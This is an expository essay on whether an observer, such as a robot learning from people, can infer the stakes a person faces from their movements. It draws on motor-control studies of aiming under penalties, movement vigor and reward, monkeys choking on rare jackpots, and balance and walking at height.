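Doubling the loss from 500 to 1,000 moves the best aim by 0.76 millimeters, which is small compared with the 5-millimeter standard deviation of single reaches, so an experimenter would have to average many reaches to detect it. With n reaches at each loss, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 5·√(2/n) millimeters, and 0.76 millimeters equals two standard errors when n is about 350. A laboratory can collect that many reaches in a session or two, but a robot learning from someone carrying a cup past a laptop will not get 350 repetitions.

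Small errors in reading the aim cause large errors in the inferred loss. If the true loss is 1,000, the best aim is 13.0 millimeters. An observer who reads the aim as 14.0 infers a loss of about 2,350, and one who reads it as 12.0 infers about 395.

The observer also needs to know the person's spread, because the shift in the best aim grows with the square of the spread. Someone with a spread of 6 millimeters who stands to lose 500 points should aim at 13.2. An observer who sees that aim but thinks her spread is 5 millimeters would infer a loss of about 1,220 points. Wolpert and Landy cite an experiment in which people reaching around an obstacle kept a wider margin when they saw it less clearly or had less control over their hand, reasons unrelated to how severe a collision would be.

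Even people who earn nearly the maximum score may not aim precisely enough to reveal the size of the loss they face. Someone who stands to lose 1,000 points but aims as if she stood to lose 500 earns an average of 86.1 points per reach, compared with 86.8 for the best aim. She would probably never notice this difference of less than 1%, but an observer who inferred the loss from her aim would estimate half its true size.

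In *Intuitive sensorimotor decisions under risk take Newtonian physics into account*, Rothkopf had people in virtual reality slide pucks toward areas that gained or lost them points. The evidence favored models in which people took friction into account. When a person slides an object, an observer would therefore also need to know how slippery she thought the surface was before inferring anything from her margin.

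### When people aim in the wrong place

In other tasks, people consistently fail to aim where they would score the most on average. Ota, Shinya and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, tested whether this happens because people don't know how much their own movements vary. Twenty-one participants moved a pen quickly across a tablet and back, trying to get as close as possible to a line 30 centimeters away. They scored more the closer they got, up to 100 points at the line, but nothing if they crossed it. Most aimed too close to the line.

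All participants made 350 scored movements on the first day and another 350 a few days later. On the second day, 11 of them also saw a display of their last 50 endpoints after each block. The display didn't improve their aim. Over the last six blocks, they aimed an average of 3.9 millimeters from the best point, compared with 3.0 millimeters for the group without the display. The results were about three times as likely if the display had no effect as if it improved aim.

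An ordinary error in aiming could make an observer wrong about the loss by a factor of two. Ota and colleagues illustrate the task with a spread of 2 centimeters, so an error of 3 millimeters is 15% of the spread. In the earlier target example, 15% of the spread is 0.75 millimeters, which is about the distance between the aim points for losses of 500 and 1,000.

Some of the 3 millimeters may be due to chance, since the average of 50 movements with a 2-centimeter spread has a standard error of nearly 3 millimeters. But people who aimed too close to the line on the first day tended to do so again on the second, which chance wouldn't explain. In an earlier study, people still weren't close to the best aim after nine days of practice.

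Ota and colleagues then removed the difficulty of moving almost entirely. They showed participants a picture of how endpoints would scatter and asked them to slide it to the best position, with no time limit. People still chose poorly when the scatter followed a bell curve. They did better when every endpoint within a fixed range was equally likely, because the best choice was then to put the edge of the range on the line. This suggests that people have trouble combining the chances with the rewards, even when they can see both.

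The money at stake was also tiny, with 100 points worth one yen. People might think harder if a laptop were at risk, but a larger loss wouldn't necessarily make the calculation easier.

Differences between people are a further problem. In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) had 120 psychology students look quickly at a bar. Looking at one half earned points and looking at the other lost twice as many, with both amounts rising toward the middle. The best place to look was in the rewarding half, a little away from the middle. People looked on average 0.84 degrees of visual angle from the middle, within the 0.66 to 1.14 degrees that Wolf and colleagues calculated as best. But the standard deviation between people was 0.56 degrees, so many were well outside that range.

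An average over 120 people can therefore look sensible even when many of them aim badly. A robot that learns from one person cannot average across people.

How well the students did depended on the feedback they got. Wolf and colleagues divided them into six groups, and the group that saw its score after every movement did best. Its members also differed least from one another, though they still tended to look too close to the penalty. Feedback about where the eye had landed and summaries of the last 30 movements helped less. People who carry cups rarely get the more useful kind of feedback, because they almost never spill one.

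In a second block, the experimenters added random errors to the feedback so that the students' eye movements would seem more variable. The best place to look moved 0.24 to 0.28 degrees further from the middle, but the students moved their gaze only 0.09 degrees, roughly a third of the way. They may have blamed the equipment for the errors, because the experimenters had told them that a different algorithm would calculate where they looked.

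If people also made only a third of the necessary adjustment when a loss increased, their movements would be much less informative. In the target example, doubling the loss from 500 to 1,000 would move the aim by 0.25 millimeters instead of 0.76. An observer who expected a full adjustment would infer that the loss had risen only to about 634. Detecting the smaller shift would take more than 3,000 reaches at each loss level.

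Competition can also change where people aim. Tanae, Ota and Takiyama tested 42 people in seven groups on a similar pen task in *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* (2021). People who played alone aimed too close to the line. Those who competed against a cautious virtual opponent moved back to roughly the best aim, while cooperating with a virtual partner or watching one made no significant difference. With only six people per group, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. The points for each movement were the same in every group, but competitors also wanted to win, so their aim reflected a stake beyond the points.

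Longer tasks give people more ways to go wrong. In *Sub-Optimal Allocation of Time in Sequential Movements* (2009), five people had a fixed time to hit two targets in sequence. Wolpert and Landy report that people spent too long on the first, even when the second was worth much more. An observer who treated the extra time as care would have wrongly concluded that the first target was worth more. In another experiment in their review, people chose routes across a surface where some areas reduced their earnings more per centimeter than others. On average, they earned 30% less than they would have on the best route.

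### A controller that dislikes variability

The aiming calculations assume that people want the highest average score. Researchers often make the same assumption when they model how people control a whole movement. In *optimal feedback control*, a person follows a rule that sets how hard to push at each moment, given the current state of the movement. The best rule minimizes the expected total penalty for effort and error. A risk-sensitive version also accounts for how much that total varies.

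Suppose a person is steering a ball that is on course to miss the center of a target by x centimeters, and the penalty is the square of the final miss. One more random push will shift the ball by an amount drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, so the average penalty is x² + v. She can reduce x by pushing the ball back toward the center, but she can't change v. If she cares only about the average penalty, she should correct the ball just as strongly whether v is large or small.

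The variance of the penalty is 4vx² + 2v², and she can change this by reducing x. With the same penalty for variability as before, θ/2 times the variance, her total becomes

(1 + 2θv)·x² + v + θv²

The last two terms are the same whatever she does. She therefore corrects the ball as if the penalty for missing were 1 + 2θv times its actual size. If 2θv equals 1, she moves exactly like a risk-neutral person who faces twice the penalty.

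An experimenter could also tell the two people apart by making the random pushes larger. Under the formula, the risk-averse person would then correct more strongly, while the risk-neutral person would correct as before.

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010) tested this prediction on six people in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*. A virtual ball took one second to reach a line, drifting randomly left and right on the way, and participants could push it sideways by moving a hand. They lost points for the square of the distance by which the ball missed and for how hard they pushed, and the screen showed both losses. The experiment combined two levels of random drift with two penalty rates for pushing, with 300 test movements in each of the four combinations.

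They then measured how strongly each person pushed near the end for every centimeter that the ball had been off center 150 milliseconds earlier. The ball's position and speed explained an average of 81% of the variation in pushing. Five of the six people corrected significantly more strongly under the larger drift when the penalty for pushing was low, and four did when it was high. Nobody became significantly more risk-seeking. The risk-averse participants gave up more points by pushing to make their misses less variable, even though this increased the total points they lost on average.

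The researchers also estimated each person's risk attitude twice, once at each penalty for pushing. The two estimates agreed for five of the six people. The sample is very small, but this agreement makes it less likely that the differences between people were only noise.

Nagengast and colleagues considered several other explanations. They had changed how hand position translated into force between the two drift levels, so people might not have fully adjusted. Comparing early movements by people who had started at different levels showed no sign of this. Simulations also showed that delayed or imprecise vision wouldn't make a risk-neutral controller behave the same way. But people may also not fully trust their own understanding of how the ball moves. A controller designed to cope with a wrong model behaves much like a risk-averse one, so strong corrections could reflect this distrust rather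 than risk aversion.

Comparing two levels of random drift would be harder with the cup of coffee. The method relies on a penalty that grows with the square of the miss, so the level of noise doesn't change how a risk-neutral person corrects a given error. Spilling coffee is more like missing the target with an edge, where even a risk-neutral person should keep a wider margin when her hand is less steady.

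People may not use a squared penalty when no experimenter sets one for them. Wolpert and Landy describe an experiment in which researchers inferred how bad people considered misses of different sizes. The inferred penalty grew with the square of the miss when misses were small, but less steeply when they were large. An observer who assumed a squared penalty throughout would misjudge how much people mind a large miss.

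### Differences in risk attitude

A year later, the same researchers found mostly the opposite attitude. In *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2011), participants chose between a fixed physical effort and a gamble. If they moved left, they always had to hold a handle 10 centimeters from the start for a second and a half, against a spring-like force. If they moved right, they aimed at a small green patch. A hit led to a shorter, easier hold, and a miss to a longer, harder one. The experimenters adjusted the size of the patch to each person's accuracy, so they knew how likely a hit was.

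They then found the average effort at which each person chose the two options equally often, for five levels of variability. Of the 14 people in the analysis, nine were risk-seeking, two were risk-averse, and three were indistinguishable from risk-neutral. When the gamble's variance was 11 square centimeters, the line fitted to the most risk-seeking person's choices gave a break-even average of about 15 centimeters. She would accept 50% more effort on average than the sure option required for a chance at an easy hold. The most risk-averse person accepted the gamble only if it averaged below about 7.8 centimeters.

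Nagengast and colleagues suggest that the two experiments gave different results because the uncertainty came from different sources. The computer moved the ball at random in the first, while the outcome of the second depended on the person's own aim, and people may be overconfident about their own movements. They didn't test this directly. If this explanation is right, the woman with the cup might be too relaxed about her own unsteady hand but more careful when a cat could jump onto the desk, even though the laptop is worth the same to her either way.

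In lotteries, people usually treat small probabilities as larger than they are. Wu, Delgado and Maloney found in 2009 that people treated small probabilities as smaller than they were in an equivalent task where the probabilities came from their own movements. If people also underestimate the probability of a rare spill, an observer who used the true probability would underestimate how bad the spill would be for them. This error would matter most for rare catastrophes.

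Small stakes may explain why the 2003 penalty experiments found no such distortions. Nagengast and colleagues point out that participants could win at most 2.5 cents and lose at most 12.5 cents on each reach. People may respond to such small amounts almost in proportion to their value, but respond very differently to losing a laptop. The earlier experiments also didn't vary the average reward and its variability separately, which made risk sensitivity harder to detect.

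An observer therefore can't assume that everyone has the same risk attitude and attribute the remaining differences in care to severity. Calibrating each person on known losses might work within one task, because the two estimates in the ball experiment agreed for five of the six people. It may not work across tasks, since Nagengast and colleagues note that a person's risk attitude can change between situations.

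Comparing the woman's trips past the laptop and the cushion would cancel a constant error, such as always passing a millimeter too close to the danger. It wouldn't cancel risk aversion, which would make the laptop seem more valuable to her, relative to the cushion, than it is.

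## When a larger reward speeds people up and when it makes them cautious

In most of the experiments so far, people with more to lose moved more slowly or kept further from the danger. But people also hurry toward things they want. If the woman with the cup were taking it to a friend she hadn't seen for years, she might walk faster than usual. An observer who took slowness as the sign of high stakes would wrongly conclude that the visit hardly mattered to her.

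The *vigor* of a movement is how quickly it starts and proceeds, relative to what is usual for its distance. A well-developed theory predicts that larger rewards increase vigor, which is the opposite of what the theory of care seems to predict.

### Why a larger reward should speed people up

A reward is usually worth more now than later, so a slow movement reduces its value. A fast movement brings the reward sooner but takes more effort. *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed* combines the two in a *utility*, a quantity that people supposedly try to make as large as possible:

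J = (α − E)/T

where α is the reward, E is the effort and T is the total time taken to get the reward.

Suppose the effort of a reach is b/T, so that reaching in half the time takes twice the energy. For a reward α, the utility is then α/T − b/T². Setting its derivative to zero gives T = 2b/α, so doubling the reward halves the best duration. Larger rewards also shorten real reaches, but by far less. Shadmehr, Huang and Ahmed (2016), in *A Representation of Effort in Decision-Making and Motor Control*, found that reaching, like walking, has a speed that uses the least energy. They argue that a reward makes it worthwhile to move less efficiently.

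### Vigor as a measure of value

Shadmehr, Reppert and colleagues (2019), in *Movement Vigor as a Reflection of Subjective Economic Utility*, propose that vigor could show how much more a person values one thing than another, while choices show only which one she prefers. Economists can measure this with lotteries. If someone is equally happy with one apple for certain and a 50% chance of three, then three apples are worth twice as much to her as one. But this assumes that she treats a 50% chance as exactly that, and people often distort probabilities. Vigor varies continuously, so it might provide the same information without a lottery.

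In one experiment that Shadmehr and colleagues review, people chose between a small sum of money immediately and a larger sum later while a camera tracked their eyes. Just before they decided, their eyes moved faster toward the option they were about to choose. The difference in speed correlated with the difference in how much they valued the two options.

The proposal is attractive, but it would need a separate calibration for each person, since some people habitually move faster than others.

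### How much faster people move

In most reaching tasks, people who hurry risk missing the target. Summerside, Shadmehr and Ahmed (2018) nearly eliminated this risk in *Vigor of reaching movements*. Twenty people held the handle of a robotic arm and moved an invisible cursor out to a ring 14 centimeters away and back. A marker showed which quarter of the ring to aim for, and crossing anywhere within a 100-degree arc around it counted as a success. In each block of 100 movements, one of the four directions earned a pleasant sound, a flash and four points. The points didn't affect anyone's pay. More than 99.9% of movements crossed the arc, so people had almost nothing to gain by being careful.

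When a direction carried a reward, participants started about 15 milliseconds sooner and took about 27 milliseconds less to reach the ring, a reduction of about 5% in each case. Their top speed rose by only 1.9%, and they went 4% further before turning around. Longer movements tend to be faster, so the extra distance may explain some of the rise in top speed, but not the shorter time to the ring, which was always 14 centimeters away. On the way back, after the reward had arrived, they moved no faster than without a reward.

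These reductions in movement time are about as small as the extra 15 milliseconds people took to reach past a martini glass, so someone reaching past a fragile glass for something she badly wanted might take her usual time.

Reward can have a larger effect on *saccades*, the quick jumps the eyes make from one point to another. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward*, the prospect of winning 50 pence raised the top speed of healthy participants' eyes from 458 to 489 degrees per second, or about 7%. However, *No evidence for location-specific main sequence modulation by monetary reward* (Grzeczkowski and Rolfs, 2025) found no sign that paying for particular target locations made saccades to those locations more vigorous.

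Vigor depends on more than the size of the reward. In two experiments with 64 people in total, *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* found that people reached more vigorously when a reward was more likely. They even adjusted their vigor partway through a reach, in proportion to how far the outcome differed from what they had expected. Their recent history of rewards also affected their vigor. An observer who sees a fast reach would therefore have trouble telling a large reward from a likely one.

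### Gains and losses

All these people stood to gain something, but Yoon, Jaleel and colleagues (2019) also tested losses in *Saccade vigor partly reflects the subjective economic value of the visual stimulus*. They had people choose among risky options, each represented by an abstract image, and used the choices to estimate how much each person valued each image. In separate trials, one image appeared in the center of the screen and the participant then looked toward a point elsewhere. Saccades started latest and moved most slowly after images that predicted a loss, and were quickest after images that predicted a gain. Between these extremes, vigor rose roughly linearly with value.

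People who placed a higher value on an image also tended to move more vigorously after seeing it. But when Yoon and colleagues used vigor to predict which of two options people chose, their predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This result also makes vigor harder to use as a measure of stakes. A large gain and a large loss are both high stakes, but they changed vigor in opposite directions, and vigor for something unimportant was in between.

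Shadmehr and colleagues describe a similar result in monkeys. A cue signaled whether a correct eye movement would earn juice, avoid an unpleasant puff of air, or only produce a sound. The monkeys' eyes moved fastest for the juice and slowest when a puff was at stake. Fear of making an error doesn't easily explain this, because the monkeys also needed to move correctly to get the juice. They may have been reluctant to act when the best possible outcome was that nothing bad happened. If so, some of the slowness people show around a possible harm may also be reluctance rather than care.

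Threats can also speed movement up. In *Voluntary modulation of saccadic peak velocity associated with individual differences in motivation*, both rewards and penalties raised the top speed of people's eye movements, but only when the task required fast saccades. The evidence is weaker for penalties, because one of the three experiments may have been too small to detect their effect and an earlier study found none.

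### Inferring value from speed

In *Précis of Vigor*, a summary of their book, Shadmehr and Ahmed (2021) suggest that a restaurant could film its customers' eyes to learn how much more they want the flan than the fruit. A commentary published with the summary objects that this is *reverse inference*. The theory explains why people move faster toward things they value more, but the restaurant would have to infer value from speed, which works only if nothing else has changed the speed.

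The commentary gives several examples where something other than reward determines vigor. A leopard stalking prey creeps, however hungry it is. A poker player who is bluffing hides how much the hand matters. When several dogs eat from one bowl, each has reason to eat faster as its expected share shrinks, so a lower expected reward goes with more vigor. A mouse should leave a room faster when a cat is more likely to catch it there, even though being in that room has become worse. The commentary concludes that vigor must increase with value only when the situations being compared are otherwise identical.

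Shadmehr and Ahmed accept in their reply, *Movement control, decision-making, and the building of Roman roads to link them* (2021), that a complete theory would have to include many more factors. The 2019 paper had already said that vigor need not rise with value when moving slowly earns more.

I think that answer defends the theory but not the general use of vigor as a measure. The leopard can maximize its reward per unit of time by creeping, as the theory requires. But an observer must know that creeping catches more prey before she can infer anything from the leopard's speed, just as she must know the failure curve for the cup.

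### When errors matter

The utility can account for errors. Suppose a person earns α points for hitting a target and loses L points for missing it, and each extra tenth of a second halves her chance of missing. Let the effort of a reach, in points, be 100 divided by its duration in tenths of a second. The table gives the duration that earns the most points per unit of time.

| Points for a hit | Points lost for a miss | Best duration |
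|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.31 s |
| 200 | 0 | 0.22 s |
| 100 | 100 | 0.39 s |
| 100 | 500 | 0.55 s |

A larger reward for success shortens the movement because it increases the penalty for delay, while a larger loss from failure lengthens it because it increases the penalty for errors. The two theories therefore don't contradict each other.

But the table applies only when every attempt is worth the same. When all the rewards double, each moment also becomes more valuable, because the person could use it to start on the next reward. Suppose instead that a single attempt offers 200 points in a long series that otherwise offers 100. A tenth of a second is still worth only about 18 points, the amount she usually earns in that time, so she gains by being more careful on that attempt. Her best duration rises to 0.37 seconds, or to 0.55 seconds if the single prize is 1,000 points.

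The same reward of 200 points should speed a person up if it is routine for them and slow them down if it is exceptional. An observer would need to know what the person usually earns as well as what is at stake this time.

With the value of time fixed like this, her care depends only on the difference between the payoffs for succeeding and failing. She should take 0.55 seconds if a hit wins 1,000 points and a miss wins nothing, and also if a hit wins 100 points and a miss loses 900. Even if we measured her care perfectly, we could tell only how much was at stake, not whether she was hoping for a gain or afraid of a loss.

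This calculation leaves out impatience for the reward. Summerside and colleagues found that people moved faster in the one direction out of four that earned points, although without impatience, a reward that needs no accuracy shouldn't change the speed of a single reach. When a valuable reward also requires accuracy, impatience speeds people up and care slows them down, so the total duration may not change much.

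### Monkeys and the jackpot

In *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* (2021), Smoulder, Pavlovsky and colleagues trained three rhesus monkeys to move a cursor quickly into a small target by reaching, then hold it there for 0.4 seconds. Before each reach, a shape or color showed whether success would earn a small, medium, large or "jackpot" reward. The jackpot was ten times the medium reward and appeared on only 5% of trials. The monkeys clearly understood the cues, because when they could choose between two targets, they picked the jackpot every time.

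The researchers made the task hard by shrinking the target and limiting the time to reach it. All three animals did better as the reward rose from small to large, then did worse for the jackpot.

| Monkey | Change in success, small to large | Change in success, large to jackpot | Sessions with a drop for the jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | +8.0% | −25.2% | 6 of 6 |
| F | +8.1% | −9.6% | 7 of 8 |
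| E | +24.5% | −17.2% | 11 of 11 |

To find out why, Smoulder and colleagues divided each reach into two phases. In the *ballistic* phase, the hand accelerates, probably before vision can correct its path. In the *homing* phase, the hand slows and the animal steers it onto the target.

The researchers estimated where the ballistic phase alone would have taken the hand by assuming that the hand's deceleration mirrored its acceleration. If the hand reached its top speed after 4 centimeters, for example, the estimated endpoint would be 8 centimeters from the start. These endpoints fell shorter as the reward grew, so the monkeys left more of the distance for the homing phase. Homing time, measured over roughly the last third of the distance, also rose progressively with reward. Slower movement overall didn't fully explain this increase.

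Other measures did not change consistently across the monkeys. Monkey F reacted faster as rewards increased, while N and E reacted more slowly for the jackpot than for the large reward. Top speed also changed differently in each animal. An observer using only reaction time and top speed would have reached different conclusions about the same jackpot depending on the monkey.

The extra caution helps explain the failures. The monkeys more often overshot the target when the reward was small, and more often stopped short or ran out of time when it was the jackpot. They failed about as often for the smallest reward as for the largest but moved quite differently, so success rates alone would not have shown how much more the jackpot mattered to them.

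Monkey F also did worse for the jackpot in a task where it had to keep the cursor on a set path and had a generous two seconds to finish, so the time limit wasn't the whole problem.

Further tests with Monkey E showed that the drop in success occurred only when the reward was both large and rare. In one test, a new cue offered the ordinary large reward as rarely as the jackpot. Success was 4.1% lower than for the usual large reward, compared with a 14.3% drop for the jackpot. In another, a new cue offered the jackpot amount as often as the ordinary rewards. Success fell by 4.5%, compared with 14.8% for the original, rare jackpot. Neither of the smaller drops was statistically significant.

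This isn't a clean test of the calculation in which an exceptional prize calls for more care than a routine one, though it loosely resembles it. The rare and common jackpots appeared in the same sessions, so the usual value of a moment was the same for both. Smoulder and colleagues suggest that the monkey may have valued the rare cue more, since it chose that cue over the common one in four of five trials, although both gave the same amount of juice. Or it may have learned a habit of reacting badly to the original cue. In either case, its caution reflected more than the amount at stake.

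### Choking under pressure

Doing worse than usual when success matters most is called *choking under pressure*. Smoulder and colleagues give an example from professional American football. From 2001 to 2019, kickers made 75% of field goals from 40 to 55 yards in the regular season. When less than two minutes remained and the kick would tie or win the game, they made 66%.

*Under pressure* (Sosnowski and Brosnan, 2023) describes three main explanations for why high stakes can hurt performance, all of which may be partly right. Worry may distract people from the task, they may pay too much attention to movements they normally make automatically, or they may become so aroused that they feel an urge to act quickly. Smoulder and colleagues favor the second as the main explanation for their monkeys, because the animals seemed to rely heavily on vision to guide the last part of the reach. But all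 three monkeys also made more false starts for the jackpot, which looks more like impulsiveness, though in one of them the increase may have been chance.

Pressure can therefore make someone slower in one part of a movement and hastier in another. It can also make them add care beyond the point where it helps, as the monkeys did. An observer who assumed that they stopped at that point would wrongly conclude that overshooting was worse for them than stopping short, when either error lost them the juice. Sosnowski and Brosnan report that some people do better under pressure, so the same stakes may produce clumsy caution in one person and an unusually good performance in another.

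### Which part of a movement to measure

Total duration is a poor guide to stakes because it combines changes that may cancel out. If a person starts 15 milliseconds sooner because she wants the prize but spends 15 milliseconds longer homing in because she is afraid of missing it, her total time stays the same. Top speed and reaction time aren't reliable either, since they changed in different directions even among three monkeys facing the same rewards.

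Homing time is the best candidate so far for a measure of the stakes. It rose across four levels of reward in all three animals, which suggests that care increases gradually as the reward grows. For someone carrying a cup past a laptop, the closest equivalent is probably the time she spends beside the laptop, where a correction could still prevent a spill. The observer could compare that time with her pace over a clear part of the desk on the same trip. Hurrying to see her friend would probably speed her up on both stretches, so the comparison would remove some of that effect.

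But the jackpot was a gain, and a monkey that missed it only went without some juice. We can't assume that homing time would rise in the same way with the size of a possible injury. An experimenter could test this by measuring homing time while varying only the penalty for a miss.

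## Walking at height and stepping over obstacles

To see how people move when a mistake could injure them, researchers often have them walk or stand on a raised surface. Raising a plank a meter off the floor makes stepping off it more harmful, but the plank is still as wide and firm as before, so walking along it takes almost the same skill.

The comparison is clearest at low heights. People steady themselves partly by watching nearby objects shift as they sway. Huppert, Wuehr and Brandt (2020) explain in *Acrophobia and visual height intolerance* that this works less well when the nearest objects are far away. Someone on a high balcony may therefore be more likely to lose her balance, and would also fall further.

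### How much people slow down

*Effects of height-induced postural threat on static and dynamic balance performance* (Wissmann, Muehlbauer and Hill, 2025) combined 25 studies with 877 healthy participants. In seven of them, people walked on the ground and at a height of 60 to 110 centimeters, and they walked more slowly at height by an average of 1.33 standard deviations. In the control group of the obstacle experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, ordinary walking speed had a standard deviation of 0.14 meters per second. If speeds varied as much in the seven height studies, people would have slowed down by about 0.19 meters per second, or 15% of their usual pace. An ordinary video could show that change, but not the 15 milliseconds that a martini glass added to a reach.

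The average is less reliable than one would expect from 877 participants. It comes only from the seven walking studies, whose results differed far more than chance would explain. The groups in two of these studies also match in their numbers of men and women, average ages and walkway, so both studies probably describe the same 31 people.

In four of the seven studies, the walkers wore a safety harness, so they were in little real danger. They must have slowed down because the walk felt dangerous, or out of a habit of being careful near an edge.

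People slowed by 1.78 standard deviations on hard tasks and 1.05 on easy ones. The hard tasks included walking along a narrow beam, keeping the arms still and doing arithmetic on the way. This may be because severity hardly matters when failure is very unlikely. Under the earlier halving curve, a person has no reason to take care until her average loss from moving carelessly exceeds about 1.44 times the burden of a unit of care.

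Suppose a walker dislikes taking one unit of care as much as losing 1 point, and a fall is as bad as losing 10 points at floor level and 1,000 at height. If she would fall once in 1,000 careless crossings of a wide plank, her average loss is 0.01 points on the floor and 1 point at height, so she shouldn't take care in either place. If she would fall once in ten careless crossings of a narrow beam, her average loss is 1 point on the floor and 100 at height, so she should take no care on the floor and about six units at height. An observer can therefore learn more about how bad a fall would be by watching people where falling is fairly likely.

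### Standing still

Adults standing still at height tend to stiffen. They tense opposing muscles around the ankles, so their bodies sway over a shorter distance and change direction more often. Wissmann and colleagues found a small decrease in sway size (0.20 standard deviations) and a large increase in sway frequency (1.06 standard deviations).

Children didn't stiffen at height but swayed 0.41 standard deviations further than on the ground, and about as often, though only three studies tested this. Wissmann and colleagues cite evidence that height arouses children more strongly than adults, so the wider sway isn't good evidence that children care less about falling. They suggest that it happens because children's control of balance is still immature. A robot that had learned the adult pattern would wrongly infer from a frightened child's sway that little was at stake.

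It isn't clear that stiffening counts as care even in adults, since it may not make a fall less likely. Huppert and colleagues propose a vicious circle in which tense muscles make balance reflexes more sensitive, so the person feels less steady and therefore more anxious. If stiffening doesn't reduce the risk of falling, an observer can't use a failure curve to infer from it how severe a fall would be. He could still measure how much people stiffen at known heights and use this to estimate an unknown height.

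### Care without slowing

IJmker, Lamoth and colleagues (2014) report in *Postural threat during walking* that people slowed down in some earlier studies of threats to balance, but kept the same speed or walked faster in others. So that speed would not vary with the threat, they had 15 young adults walk on a treadmill, which set the pace, and measured how much energy the walkers used. A machine occasionally pulled the walkers sideways by the hips, and they had to stay on a path that was 100, 50 or 30 centimeters wide.

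People used 13.6% more energy to walk a given distance on the narrowest path than on the wide path without any pulls. Their leg muscles worked harder, but their strides were only 2.2% shorter. This extra effort was part of what they gave up for safety, and most of it would not have been visible on camera.

However, the pulls and narrow paths changed how likely people were to lose their balance, but not the consequences of a fall. On the wide path, the pulls alone increased energy use by only 1.6%, which could have been due to chance. An earlier study cited by IJmker and colleagues comes closer to testing severity. Its experimenters raised a treadmill above the ground and found that running on it took about 3% more energy.

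Kluft, Bruijn and colleagues (2020) also fixed the pace in *The influence of postural threat on strategy selection in a stepping-down paradigm*. Twenty-four adults aged 65 or over walked along a platform with a small step down in the middle, keeping up with a row of moving lights. People usually land on the heel after a very small step down and on the toes after a larger one. Landing on the toes takes more muscular effort but is safer because it absorbs more of the energy of the drop.

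The experimenters varied the height of the step to find the point at which each person was equally likely to land either way. This switching point averaged 4.3 centimeters with the platform on the floor and 3.3 centimeters with it raised 78 centimeters. The results were about 14 times as likely if raising the platform lowered the switching point as if it made no difference.

At the switching point, the person finds the extra safety of a toe landing roughly worth the extra effort. An observer who knew how much effort and safety each landing involved could, in principle, estimate how much worse a fall from the platform seemed to that person.

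The experiment also bears on whether people have separate ordinary and careful ways of moving. When Kluft and colleagues compared only the heel landings of 13 people, they found no difference in how the knee and ankle moved at the two heights. People seem to have taken more care by choosing the safer toe landing more often. An observer could therefore have learned very little from a single landing, and would have needed the proportion of toe landings over many trials to see a gradual response to height.

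### Keeping the risk constant

*Behavioral risk models explain locomotor and balance changes when walking* (Seddighi, Woo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people adjust how carefully they move to keep their expected loss constant. Expected loss is the probability of a fall multiplied by how bad it would be. Under this rule, if a fall becomes ten times as bad, people move so that it becomes a tenth as likely.

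Two virtual reality experiments tested this, one on a straight walkway and the other on a curved path where the position of the drop varied. People kept further from a high edge when they could. When they couldn't, they moved more slowly from side to side. Both changes make a fall less likely, as the rule predicts. The rule also predicts how much less likely a fall should become, but that is harder to test because people almost never fall.

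The earlier theory of care leads to the same rule in one case. Under the halving curve, the best amount of care leaves an expected loss of

p·L = k / ln 2

where p is the remaining probability of failure, L is the loss and k is the price of a unit of care. This is about 1.44k, whatever the loss. A person who stands to lose 92 points and one who stands to lose 1,477 would both stop adding care at this level.

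Other failure curves give a different answer. If the probability of failure is inversely proportional to the square of care, the expected loss remaining at the optimal amount of care, c, is kc/2. This loss doubles when the optimal amount rises from 4 units to 8, so people who choose optimally would accept more expected loss when the stakes are higher.

If the rule holds, the ratio of two dangers' severities is the inverse of the ratio of their failure rates. An observer could then compare the dangers by counting failures, without measuring speed or margin, though he would need to see enough failures.

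### Where the response levels off

Most experiments compare ground level with a single height, but early experiments at several heights suggest that people take more care as the drop gets larger. As experimenters raised a platform to 1.6 meters, people standing on it swayed less far and more often.

The response to height eventually levels off. On a tall building under construction, most people's fear was already at its highest on the fourth floor, though a few were more afraid on the 20th. Huppert and colleagues report no significant difference between the fear people felt at 20, 50 and 100 meters.

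In 2019, Wuehr and colleagues tested this with virtual reality, using seven heights from 0.5 to 100 meters. Participants ranged from people comfortable with heights to people with *acrophobia*, a fear of heights severe enough to count as a phobia. Stiffening and body sway increased steadily up to 20 meters and then leveled off. Anxiety kept rising to about 40 meters, or 70 meters in people with acrophobia.

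This is good evidence that the response is graded, at least up to 20 meters, rather than just a switch between an ordinary and a careful way of standing. The results above 20 meters are harder to interpret.

If stiffening depends on how bad a fall would be, it should level off at around the height where a fall is almost certain to be fatal. Someone who falls 20 meters hits the ground at about 70 kilometers per hour and usually dies, so a fall from 100 meters is hardly worse. The plateau therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people can't tell a large danger from an enormous one.

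The anxiety ratings fit this explanation less well. People who thought that falls from 20 and 40 meters were equally deadly would have no obvious reason to be more anxious at 40. They may have thought they had some chance of surviving the shorter fall, or anxiety may depend on how the drop looks as well as on how much harm a fall would do.

It is also possible that people were already as stiff as they could usefully be. An experimenter could test this by narrowing the ledge at 40 meters, which would make a fall more likely but no more severe. If people stiffened further, they hadn't reached a physical limit. She could also ask how likely they thought they were to survive a fall from each height.

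The cause of this leveling off matters when more than the person's own life is at stake, for instance if she is carrying a child. If stiffening levels off only because death is the worst that can happen to her, she could stiffen more to avoid an even worse loss. If her muscles are already at their limit, she can't stiffen more, and an observer would learn only that the possible loss was very large.

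### Virtual drops and real fear

The participants stiffened even though they knew they could not fall off a virtual building, so their movements reflected how dangerous the drop felt rather than their actual danger.

In an earlier experiment that Huppert and colleagues describe, healthy people walked along a narrow walkway 3.5 meters up, and the experimenters sometimes hid the drop behind scenery that resembled ground level. People still walked cautiously when the drop was hidden, because they knew it was there. So people can be careful around a danger they know about but can't see, and also around one they see but know isn't real. An observer can't predict how careful someone will be from their beliefs alone or from what they see alone.

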